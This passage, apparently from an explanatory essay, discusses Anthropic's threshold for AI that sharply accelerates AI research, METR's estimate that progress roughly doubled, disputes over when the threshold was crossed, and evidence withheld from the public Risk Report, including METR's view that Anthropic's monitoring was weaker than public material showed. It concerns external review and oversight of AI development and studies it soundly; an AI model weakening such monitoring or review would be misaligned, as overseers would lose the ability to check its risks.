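Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company crosses it if it observes or expects twice the usual rate of progress and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define, and revised the wording in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers.

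In the autumn, METR spent weeks inside the company studying this question. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

The range extends both above and below two, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather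 than on what it had observed from current ones.

If METR's suspicion is right, the trigger went unrecognised for almost four months. This matters because Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and omits information important to judging the risk. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so an error in its own favour can also prevent the review that would have corrected it. In this case, METR was already involved by invitation. At a more secretive company, probably nobody outside would have known enough to disagree.

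### Evidence the public can't see

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating left out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had removed it. METR could disclose the removal and say that some of its conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have shown competitors how to go faster. "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work," he wrote.

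The reason is serious, since a safety report that helped every developer speed up would defeat its purpose. But readers then have to rely on METR's judgment about evidence they can't see, which makes Gyges's doubts about METR's independence matter much more.

Missing evidence can also make a company look better than it is. METR said in its October review that examples withheld from the public Risk Report led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

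A second evaluator could help even if the evidence stayed private. Anthropic's policy already allows several reviewers to see private versions of a Risk Report. If two organisations with no ties to each other studied the same evidence separately and published their conclusions on the same day, readers could at least see whether they agreed. The engineers who rechecked the auditors' readings in Gujarat served much the same purpose.
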